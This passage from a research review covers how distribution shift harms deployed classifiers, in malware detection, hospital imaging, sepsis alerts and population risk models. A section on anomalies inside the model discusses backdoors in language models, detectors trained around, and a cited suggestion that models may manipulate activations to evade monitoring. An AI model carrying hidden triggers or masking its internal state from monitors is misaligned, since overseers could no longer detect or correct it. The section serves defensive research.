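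Labelling often takes a lot of time as well. At five minutes per image, a radiologist needs about 53 hours to label 640 images and 375 hours to label 4,500. Labelling only the most unusual images would save time, but it would distort the results of every monitor that uses labels, including PPRM, for the same reason that it distorted those of the earlier malignancy heuristic.

The classifier's own decisions can also distort the labels. Suppose the hospital does further tests only on patients the classifier flags, and records everyone else as healthy:

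| Per 1,000 patients, 100 with pneumonia | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias missed | 30 | 60 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |
| True error | 8% | 11% |
| Error in the hospital's records | 5% | 5% |

After the shift, the classifier misses twice as many pneumonias, but the hospital records every missed case as a correct "healthy" prediction, so the recorded error doesn't change. A monitor that uses these records couldn't detect the increase, however many labels it had. To detect it, the hospital has to test some of the patients the classifier didn't flag. In a random sample of 300 of them, it would find about 10 missed pneumonias before the shift and about 20 after it.

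Treatment can distort labels in the other direction. If a model predicts that a patient will get worse, and doctors prevent this by acting on the warning, the records show a false alarm. The model could then appear to become less accurate as it prompts more successful treatment. Random labelling doesn't solve this, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

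## Security studies in which an attacker causes the shift

An attacker looks for changes that make a model fail, whereas a new scanner changes Hospital B's X-rays regardless of which images the classifier gets wrong. For example, someone who writes malicious phone apps wants them to look like the harmless apps that a detector has learned to accept, so the most harmful shift can also be the hardest to detect.

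The harm can come from only a few cases. Suppose a company receives 100,000 files in a month, and its malware detector misses just one file, which carries ransomware. This miss raises the detector's error rate by 0.001 percentage points. A random sample of 300 labelled files would estimate average accuracy well but have only a 0.3% chance of including the ransomware.

Past error rates are a poor guide too. A detector that caught 95% of last year's attacks may not catch 95% of this year's, because attackers abandon methods that stop working. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would probably succeed at least once in 14 attempts.

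### Average and worst-case harm

The malignancy of a shift, as defined earlier, is the rise in average loss on one target distribution, Q. An attacker can choose among many. If S is the set of target distributions that the attacker can afford to bring about, the worst-case harm is

max over Q in S of [ R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ]

Suppose the loss is the share of malicious programs that a detector misses, and a malware writer has these options:

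| Change to the program | Cost to the attacker | Share of last year's attacks | Share the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 90% | 5% |
| Minor | $1,000 | 8% | 20% |
| Major | $20,000 | 2% | 60% |
| Designed for this detector | $200,000 | 0% | 95% |

The detector misses an average of 7.3% across last year's attacks. An attacker with $1,000 to spend can raise that rate to 20% for their own programs, and one with $20,000 can raise it to 60%. Last year's records don't show how much the next attacker can spend, and they contain no examples of the attack in the last row because nobody has tried it yet.

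The defender therefore has to specify S in a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes threat models by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In its threat model, the attacker doesn't know the classifier's design or when it retrains, but does know which features it uses and can manipulate training data. If a real attacker also learns the design, S grows and the worst-case harm may rise, even though the defender's data haven't changed. As with the identifiability theorem, the answer depends on an assumption that the data don't contain. Assuming that the attacker can do anything is also unhelpful, because the worst case is then 100% for every detector.

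### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose one input in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| Per 100,000 inputs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden et al., 2024) cites an estimate that an average company can manually label 80 objects a day, so checking these alarms would take 64 days. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

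In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for intrusion detection. As Kan and colleagues summarise it, true and false positive rates are misleading when most traffic is harmless. They also credit Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who wrote about machine learning for intrusion detection in 2010, with guidelines for sound security evaluations.

The number of alarms is also a poor sign of harm. If a new kind of attack halves the true positive rate in the example, the detector misses about 53 attacks instead of 5, but the number of alarms falls by less than 1%, which an operator watching only that number would probably not notice.

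The base rate differs greatly between settings. Kan and colleagues collected estimates that about 6% to 16% of Android apps are malware, and they used 10% in their tests. At that rate, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

### Malware classifiers tested in order of time

Researchers have reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android malware classifiers. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that unrealistic tests had inflated such scores. The conference paper, which Kan and colleagues later extended, tested three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

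A common mistake is to mix apps from all years and split them at random into training and test sets. New malware often comes in families of similar programs. A random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training data, so the classifier has already learned from programs similar to the "new" malware in the test set. In real use, some families don't exist yet when the developer trains the classifier.

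Another mistake is to test on too high a proportion of malware. Suppose a detector finds 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of 1,000 test apps are malware, it raises 60 correct alarms and 45 false ones, and its F1 is 0.59. If 90% are malware, it raises 540 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 is 0.75, although the detector has not changed.

The extended study sets three rules for a realistic test:

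1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in the real world.

Kan and colleagues applied these rules to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained two classifiers on the apps from 2014 and did not update them. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. These are their F1 scores:

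| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits of all years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The decline was much smaller for other kinds of file. A classifier for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF documents averaged 0.97 over ten weeks, though ten weeks may be too short for much to change. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), however, the F1 of a Windows classifier trained on unpacked programs fell from 99.5% to 72.6% on packed programs, whose contents have been compressed or encrypted. Rejecting uncertain predictions did not reliably solve the problem, because when uncertainty was judged from the classifier's own probabilities, more of the wrong predictions tended to be accepted under this shift.

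Newer benchmarks cover more than a decade. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, used 858,859 apps from the same years and described each one in three ways: by its code and permissions (static features), by its behaviour when running, and by which functions call which. Both studies trained classifiers on the earliest apps and tested them on later ones. These are the results for LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees:

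| | Shortly after or during the training years | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, F1 | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% |
| LAMDA, malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| LAMDA, harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| McNdroid, F1 with static features | 91.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% |

Results on LAMDA varied widely from year to year, and some of the variation in F1 may come from the number of malicious apps available. F1 falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector works as well as before. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but found too little malware in 2017 and from 2023 to 2025, and the two sharpest drops in F1 came in 2017 and 2024. But detection did get worse, because the share of malware missed, which doesn't depend on how common malware is, rose to well over half.

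These studies show what happens to a classifier as software and attacks change together. They don't separate the drift that attackers cause from the drift that Android updates and ordinary developers cause. The malware writers weren't necessarily responding to the classifiers in the tests, and an attacker who targeted one of those classifiers might do more harm.

### Older data, larger shifts, uneven harm

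These classifiers sometimes improved as the apps moved further from the training data, so the size of the shift alone did not determine its harm. In LAMDA, the distance between two years' features grew with the gap between the years, yet F1 partly recovered in 2019–2022 after a low in 2017 and 2018. In McNdroid, a LightGBM classifier with its best combination of feature types scored 39.7% in 2016–2017 and 47.9% in 2018–2025, even though the features had drifted further from 2013 by then.

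The two papers also disagree about which apps changed most. Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps behaved more consistently over time. Kamol and colleagues measured drift separately for each class and found that harmless apps had drifted more than malware, especially in their function calls. Both datasets come from the same archive of apps and use the same rule for labelling malware, so this finding casts some doubt on Haque and colleagues' explanation.

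The results are compatible if the harmless apps changed a lot without entering the classifier's mistake region, while smaller changes in malware were enough to make it look harmless. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

### Choosing which apps to check

An operator can slow the decline by labelling new apps and retraining the classifier every month. Labelling everything costs too much, so active learning picks the apps about which the classifier is least certain. Another method puts uncertain apps in quarantine until someone checks them. Kan and colleagues compared these options over four years:

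| Method | Apps to label | Apps to quarantine (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | Average F1, Drebin | Average F1, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label about 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label about 5% a month | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label about 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Quarantine uncertain apps | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

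Labelling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the benefit of labelling all of them. At 80 apps a day, labelling 1% would take about 25 days of work over the four years, while labelling all of them would take almost seven years.

The quarantine in this comparison used Transcendent, a 2022 successor to the 2017 system Transcend. Transcendent compares a new app with labelled apps from the class that the classifier predicts. Suppose the classifier calls an app harmless, and only 6 of 200 labelled harmless apps fit their class as badly as the new one does. The prediction then has a credibility of 3%. Transcendent rejects predictions whose credibility is below a threshold, with a separate threshold for each class.

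CADE, a system from 2021, trains a network to place apps of the same class close together, then measures how far a new app lies from the centre of each class. To allow for classes that are naturally spread out, it compares this distance with those of the class's own members. If the members lie at a median distance of 2 from the centre, with a median absolute deviation of 0.5, an app at a distance of 5 scores (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6. CADE uses the lowest score over all classes, and in the LAMDA experiments an app counted as drifted if that score was above 3.5.

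Both systems produce a ranking of apps for analysts to check, on the assumption that the strangest apps are the likeliest errors. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested that assumption on Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained classifiers on the apps from 2021, retrained them each month with 400 new labels, and evaluated 16 combinations of classifier and uncertainty score over 30 months. These are four of them:

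| Score | What makes an app uncertain | Share of errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | AUROC for finding errors, first and last six months | F1 before and after rejecting uncertain apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Low probability for the predicted class | 30.3% | 0.72, 0.65 | 38.5%, 31.1% |
| Transcendent, with DeepDrebin | Low credibility | 26.7% | 0.71, 0.61 | 38.4%, 45.4% |
| CADE | Distance from the nearest class | 18.0% | 0.56, 0.51 | 38.3%, 42.5% |
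| HCC | Poor match with the nearest training apps | 17.2% | 0.62, 0.48 | 39.1%, 43.2% |

Choosing 400 apps at random would have captured 11.7% of each month's errors on average. All 16 scores did better, but none captured more than 30.6%, so analysts who checked the 400 most uncertain apps would have missed most of the errors.

Among the 1% of apps that CADE's distance score ranked as most familiar, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the average error rate. Malware that closely resembles familiar harmless apps could explain this, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The researchers used an adapted version of CADE, so the original might behave differently. But CADE also did badly in McNdroid. With static features, its performance score fell from 92.4 in 2014 to 20.6 in 2018–2025, compared with a fall from 95.9 to 70.5 for an active-learning method with 400 labels a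 month.

DeepDrebin ranked errors relatively well, yet rejecting its uncertain predictions lowered the F1 of those that remained (last column of the table), because many of the rejected predictions were correct detections of malware. F1 on the remaining predictions can therefore get worse even when the ranking of errors is useful. An analyst would presumably confirm many of the rejected detections, so the lower F1 doesn't mean that the whole system would catch less malware.

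Every combination lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month on these data. Herzog and colleagues tested some of the same methods on three older datasets and found a mild decline or none. A measured rate of decline therefore applies to a particular collection of apps, and an operator can't use it to predict next year's losses.

### Attackers who know the detector

A developer might add a second model to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make a classifier err. Such detectors have often worked against the attacks their designers tried but failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detectors and showed that an informed attacker could defeat all of them, even though deceiving the classifier and the detector together is harder than deceiving one of them.

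Testing against attacks that ignore the detector therefore gives an estimate for one part of S. That estimate may still be useful if the likely attackers know little about the system, but it doesn't bound the worst case.

Detectors that adapt have another weakness, because an attacker may supply some of the data they learn from. Kuppa and Le-Khac warn that attackers can mislead a drift detector into adapting to artificial changes. Gradual changes are a particular risk, especially when no person checks the labels, as in the method of Mousavipour and colleagues.

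Without updates, the Android classifiers lost much of their accuracy within two years. Frequent updates without reliable labels, however, give an attacker more influence over what the detector accepts. Labels from analysts reduce that influence, but Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling even 0.01% of a stream of a million web samples a day would take eight hours of continuous work.

Their own detector combines the distance between individual samples with the distance between groups, and they report that it resists drift caused by attackers. Their threat model assumes the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use, so the claim doesn't cover attackers who do know.

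### Anomalies inside the model

An attacker can also change the model instead of its inputs by training it to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. The trigger may be a common-looking phrase, so a detector that examines only the input may miss it too.

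Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input if the model's internal process for producing an answer looks unlike its process on trusted inputs. It compares activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, or other measures of the network's internal workings. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from backdoor detection, which typically makes the additional assumption that a rare word or pattern causes the bad behaviour. One of the paper's detectors applies the Mahalanobis distance, described earlier for image features, to a language model's activations. Others use attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to the output.

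Some results on language models are very good. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on models with three kinds of backdoor: one with a simple trigger, one with a more complex trigger that depends on context, and one designed to evade activation detectors. The researchers tested each model after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training samples to see whether detection changed as the backdoor became established. After 4,096 samples, every method they compared detected the simple trigger with an AUROC above 0.94.

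The paper also reports that earlier researchers had defeated activation-based detectors by changing how they trained the backdoor. Its own method doesn't depend on activation patterns, and it detected the hidden backdoor perfectly, which is good evidence that it doesn't share the older detectors' weakness. However, that backdoor was designed to evade the older detectors, so the result doesn't show how the new method would perform against an attacker who had prepared for it.

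How a backdoor enters the model may also matter. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which inputs with triggers produced abnormal activations, and another suggesting that models may manipulate their activations to evade monitoring. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied GAPERON, a family of language models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in their training. The paper suggests that backdoors from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, may work through the model's normal machinery. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activations could miss them, and good results on backdoors added later might not carry over.

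The base-rate problem applies here too, even with a high AUROC. If one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million inputs, and at most 10 alarms could be correct.

A correct alarm is weak evidence of harm. The triggers in GAPERON are harmless by design, yet a perfect detector would still flag them. A trigger that made a model give dangerous instructions wouldn't necessarily get a higher anomaly score.

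### Partial measures of security harm

A validated scale of security harm would give each shift a number, and researchers would have shown that the number predicts the damage attackers later do. None of the studies discussed here provides one. They offer, or could be combined with, three partial measures:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | The share of attacks that get past the model | The damage from each successful attack |
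| Cost to the attacker | The money, time, knowledge or access that an attack requires | How many attackers can pay that cost, and what they gain |
| Analyst workload | Apps to label, alarms to check, apps in quarantine | Attacks that nobody selects for checking |

The malware studies measure attack success most directly. In LAMDA, LightGBM missed 64% of malware in 2018–2025. Like average accuracy, this figure weights every mistake equally, so a missed app that causes $20 of damage counts as much as one that steals $400,000.

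Cost to the attacker is harder to study, because collections of old malware don't show what attackers spent to make it. In experiments, researchers can limit an attack, for example by capping how much it may change an input, but they still have to relate those limits to real costs. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $20,000 could stop an attacker who expects to earn $5,000 from it but not one who expects to earn $1 million.

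Analyst workload is easy to count, but it depends on the detector as well as on the shift. The comparison of Drebin and DeepDrebin reports it in detail. Herzog and colleagues set a monthly limit that should have sent 11.7% of apps to analysts on average. With the same apps, CADE classifier and predictions, the distance score sent 12.7% and the ordinary class probability sent 23.6%. An operator could mistake the higher figure for a sign of a more serious attack.

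To validate a scale, researchers would need to score many shifts in advance and compare the scores with the losses that followed. Organisations would have to share records of their losses from attacks, including attacks they discovered late. Even a scale that passed this test could stop working once defenders relied on it, because attackers would have a reason to look for harmful shifts that score low.

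## Field observations and practitioner surveys

In the field, researchers can compare a shift with the harm it caused only if someone has both tested the inputs for shift and collected correct labels. Most of the studies below are therefore retrospective, with researchers running a model on old records whose outcomes were already known.

### Chest X-rays during the first COVID-19 wave

When the first wave of COVID-19 began in Ontario in March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs quickly went from uncommon to common on hospital X-rays, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether a shift detector would have detected these changes. They used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a three-site hospital system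 in Mississauga.

The classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The monitor combined an autoencoder's summary of each image with the classifier's outputs, then used an MMD test to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one. The monitor detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC across the findings barely changed.

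This is a clear example of a detected shift with stable measured performance, but it doesn't prove that the shift was harmless. The classifier had no label for COVID-19, so its AUROC didn't measure whether it missed the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make such software less accurate too. An average over many findings can also hide a drop in performance on one of them. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for some individual findings moved more.

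The monitor detected some simulated shifts in patient demographics much more easily than others. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. The researchers couldn't explain this difference. AUROC stayed fairly stable under most of these shifts. With samples of 500, the monitor never detected an increase in male patients, even at 50%, but a small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

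Kore and colleagues recommend using an alarm to decide when to pay for new labels. They also point out that an alarm can help a hospital that already labels a regular sample. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are men, so each month it checks the classifier on 90 men and 10 women. The false positive rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, which gives 9.2% overall. If the patients become 90% women, the true overall rate rises to 18.8%, but a sample with the old quotas still gives 9.2%. With a shift alarm, the hospital would know to change the quotas.

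### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

The three hospital systems in Zech and colleagues' study were the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. The researchers trained classifiers on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both. These are the AUROCs for detecting pneumonia in new images:

| Training data | New images from the same source | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
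|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. A domain classifier would therefore have separated the two sets almost perfectly, but AUROC fell by only 5.5 points in one direction and 8.5 in the other.

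The smaller drops at Indiana were not statistically significant for the classifiers trained at a single hospital. This is weak evidence that the move was harmless, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH classifier there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a loss of ten points.

The classifier trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUROC, from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana, but the 0.931 overstated how well it detected pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image was enough to give an AUROC of 0.861. Within either hospital, the classifier scored no higher than 0.805, slightly below its score at Indiana. A shift can therefore look more harmful than it is when a model can use a shortcut to score well on the source test.

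AUROC also does not measure calibration, which was often very poor. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai classifier read NIH images and 10.4 when the NIH classifier read Mount Sinai images. A doctor who relied on the stated probability of pneumonia would have had a much bigger problem than the AUROCs suggest.

Some of the measured loss may come from the labels rather than the classifiers. People labelled Indiana's images from the written reports, while two language-processing systems labelled the others. A difference in how these methods define pneumonia would look like a difference in performance.

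### More sepsis alerts for fewer patients

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used commercial system that warns hospital staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case:

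| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only patients who never triggered alerts had disappeared, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day, and the share would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts must have come from new patients or changes in the patients who remained.

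The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, reportedly because nurses complained that there were too many. This is a rare documented case of staff switching off a model during a distribution shift. Wong and colleagues didn't evaluate the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether it had declined. Many of the additional alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first COVID-19 wave needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time, and that many hospitals designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, which may not suit COVID-19 patients.

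A loss function that counts only wrong predictions would not include this burden. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, the increase from 953 to 1,363 alerts a day adds about 68 hours of daily work across the 24 hospitals, whether or not the alerts are correct.

The number of alerts also depends on where a hospital sets its threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the Epic model at several institutions. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one institution needed a threshold of 14 and another 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copies another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or miss far too many cases, even if the model ranks patients well at both.

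### When outcomes arrive months later

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) scores more than five million patients for their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. It trained the model on records from 2016 and put it into use in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients. A patient counts as high-risk if the score is in the top 10%. Their figures for the first and last years convert to these numbers:

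| Per 10,000 veterans | Scored in 2016 | Scored in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, hospitalised or died | 182 | 142 |
| Flagged, neither | 817 | 857 |
| Not flagged, hospitalised or died | 194 | 154 |
| Not flagged, neither | 8,805 | 8,845 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Share of flagged veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | 18% | 14% |

The model made 40 more false alarms and missed 40 fewer cases, so its accuracy stayed the same and the shift was benign by that measure. But a clinic that contacts everyone on the high-risk list would have found that a smaller share of them needed help. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate added 18,288 false alarms in the final year.

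Nineteen inputs had also shifted markedly by 2020, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and blood test results. An input monitor would probably have raised an alarm at about the right time, but it might have led engineers to the wrong cause. A model retrained without the suspect inputs showed just as large a decline in performance.

A fall in the outcome rate explains the decline better. The share of veterans who were hospitalised or died within 90 days dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the model continued to flag 10% of them. Even if the model had found the same share of cases as in 2016, only about 14% of its flags would have been correct, so nearly all of the decline would have occurred anyway.

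The drop in outcomes is hard to interpret. During the pandemic, some veterans may have avoided hospital although they were as ill as those admitted in earlier years. If they survived, the model's warnings about them would count as false alarms. In that case, the model would still have identified sick patients, but the recorded outcome would have become a worse measure of sickness.

Kolla and colleagues used scores from each December and outcomes from the following March, so even with perfect records, nobody could have fully checked a score for three months. By then the VA had already used it. Several VA offices also track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, and false alarms in the high-risk group make that statistic less reliable.

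Lenders may have to wait years to learn whether a shift has made a model less accurate. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve two-year loans. It can test this month's applicants for changes in age or income immediately, but it must wait two years to learn how many of those it approved repay in full. If a recession makes people with the same incomes more likely to default, the applications may look normal while losses build up. The bank also never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

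### Losses that depend on the measure or the group

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they ran an MMD test on the model's outputs.

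In 2015, two of the hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, but the monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, it did detect shifts when the numbers of two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, changed. The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and BNP changes were associated with a fall of 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. These losses are large, but the researchers examined many diagnostic groups, some small, so the most extreme results may be partly due to chance.

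Whether a shift looked harmful could also depend on the performance metric. When the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. The precision-recall curve shows what share of alarms are correct as the model identifies more of the deaths, so it is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when deaths are rare.

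*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found a similar conflict at a single hospital where about 1% of surgical patients died. In the first pandemic wave, the trade-off between precision and recall became drastically worse, while the AUROC of the XGBoost models hardly changed. The number of patients was small, but the result suggests that a stable AUROC does not prove a shift is benign.

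Good evidence of lost accuracy without a visible shift is harder to find. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case. A classifier detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. Both sets began in early 2020, but one ended in February 2021 and the other in January 2022. Someone who knew only where and when the images came from might not have expected such a difference, though a statistical test might still have found differences between the images. One possible explanation was an unrepresentative division into training and test data, so the researchers repeated the division 200 times.

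Other models have performed fairly well under obvious changes. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports an AUROC of 0.88 in development, 0.84 among pandemic patients and 0.82 at seven outside hospitals, despite large differences in patients and medical practice. Whether a drop of 0.04 to 0.06 is acceptable depends on what doctors do with the warnings.

Subasri and colleagues also compared retraining on a fixed schedule, every 7 to 60 days, with retraining when the monitor detected a shift. They report that shift-triggered retraining significantly improved performance during the pandemic. They optimised several settings, including the p-value threshold and the amount of recent data, so a hospital that had to choose these in advance might benefit less.

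Retraining also requires recent outcomes. A hospital that has them can use some to measure the model's loss of accuracy before deciding whether to retrain. The hospital can use the shift alarm to avoid checking accuracy constantly, but the alarm doesn't have to be its only evidence for changing the model.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Counting these cases wouldn't show how often a detected shift in a hospital turns out to be harmful, because most of them involve COVID-19 and so are repeated observations of one extraordinary event. In the VA data from before the pandemic, neither the inputs nor performance changed notably between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Performance also hardly fell over several years in D3M's hospital experiment.

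How researchers find cases also affects which mismatches between alarms and harm they document. A hospital that collects labels only after a shift alarm can discover that the shift was harmless, but it will rarely discover a loss of accuracy that set off no alarm. The small number of documented losses without an alarm is therefore poor evidence that they are uncommon.

Even a study that collects labels continuously may have too few to tell whether performance has changed. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* followed a COVID-19 diagnostic tool in use and reported AUROCs of 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74 in successive periods. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.74 for the second period and from 0.65 to 0.83 for the fourth. Performance may have been stable, or it may have changed by several points in either direction.

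### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). The document draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. Workshop participants included model developers, companies that use AI, outside evaluators, academics and federal staff. Attendance at the workshops adds up to 216, but the document also gives a total of over 250.

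The researchers sorted workshop remarks by topic, working from written notes instead of recordings. They didn't test any monitors or measure how well organisations use them. The results show which problems practitioners raised, but not how common those problems are.

Participants asked basic questions about drift, such as "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" They also asked how monitoring should work when its results quickly lead to changes in the system. This is difficult because the old baseline may no longer apply after each change.

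Participants said that a lack of good ground truth (reliable correct answers) made performance hard to measure. In the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, labels from systems in use are likewise often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get. Input monitoring risks this because a company can count unusual inputs every hour but may wait months to learn whether the predictions were right.

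Participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. One said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Kore and colleagues likewise say hospitals need guidance on what to do after detecting drift. Without such guidance, staff have to decide during an incident whether to collect labels, retrain the model or switch it off.

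Participants did not agree on how often to check, either. They asked whether checks should follow a schedule, respond to events or do both, and one wondered whether "continuous" monitoring had to be continuous. The sequential methods described earlier make frequent checks statistically safe, but an organisation still has to decide how much delay it can accept and how much labelling it can do.

NIST AI 800-4 focuses particularly on generative AI, where harm is harder to define. A pneumonia classifier has a fixed task, so its owner can calculate an error rate once the diagnoses are known. A general-purpose language model may summarise contracts, write code and answer medical questions for the same company. Participants said that metrics varied so much between uses that they couldn't easily build shared monitoring tools. Rao and colleagues also cite work noting that, without good reference data,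 evaluators often can't reliably decide whether a language model's answer is correct.

For such a system, R_Q(f) − R_P(f) has no single value until someone chooses a loss for each use and decides how much weight to give each use. Suppose a change in users' prompts makes the model's code better and its medical answers worse. The company could report an improvement or a decline, depending on the weights. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt, so the company would need repeated trials to separate a change in performance from ordinary variation.

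User complaints could fill some of the gap, as the nurses' reports did in Michigan. But a workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic feedback requests, or answer only when unhappy. Complaints can alert a company to a problem, but their number is a poor estimate of the error rate. Rao and colleagues give no figures for how many organisations use drift alarms, how many alarms staff ignore or what usually leads to retraining.
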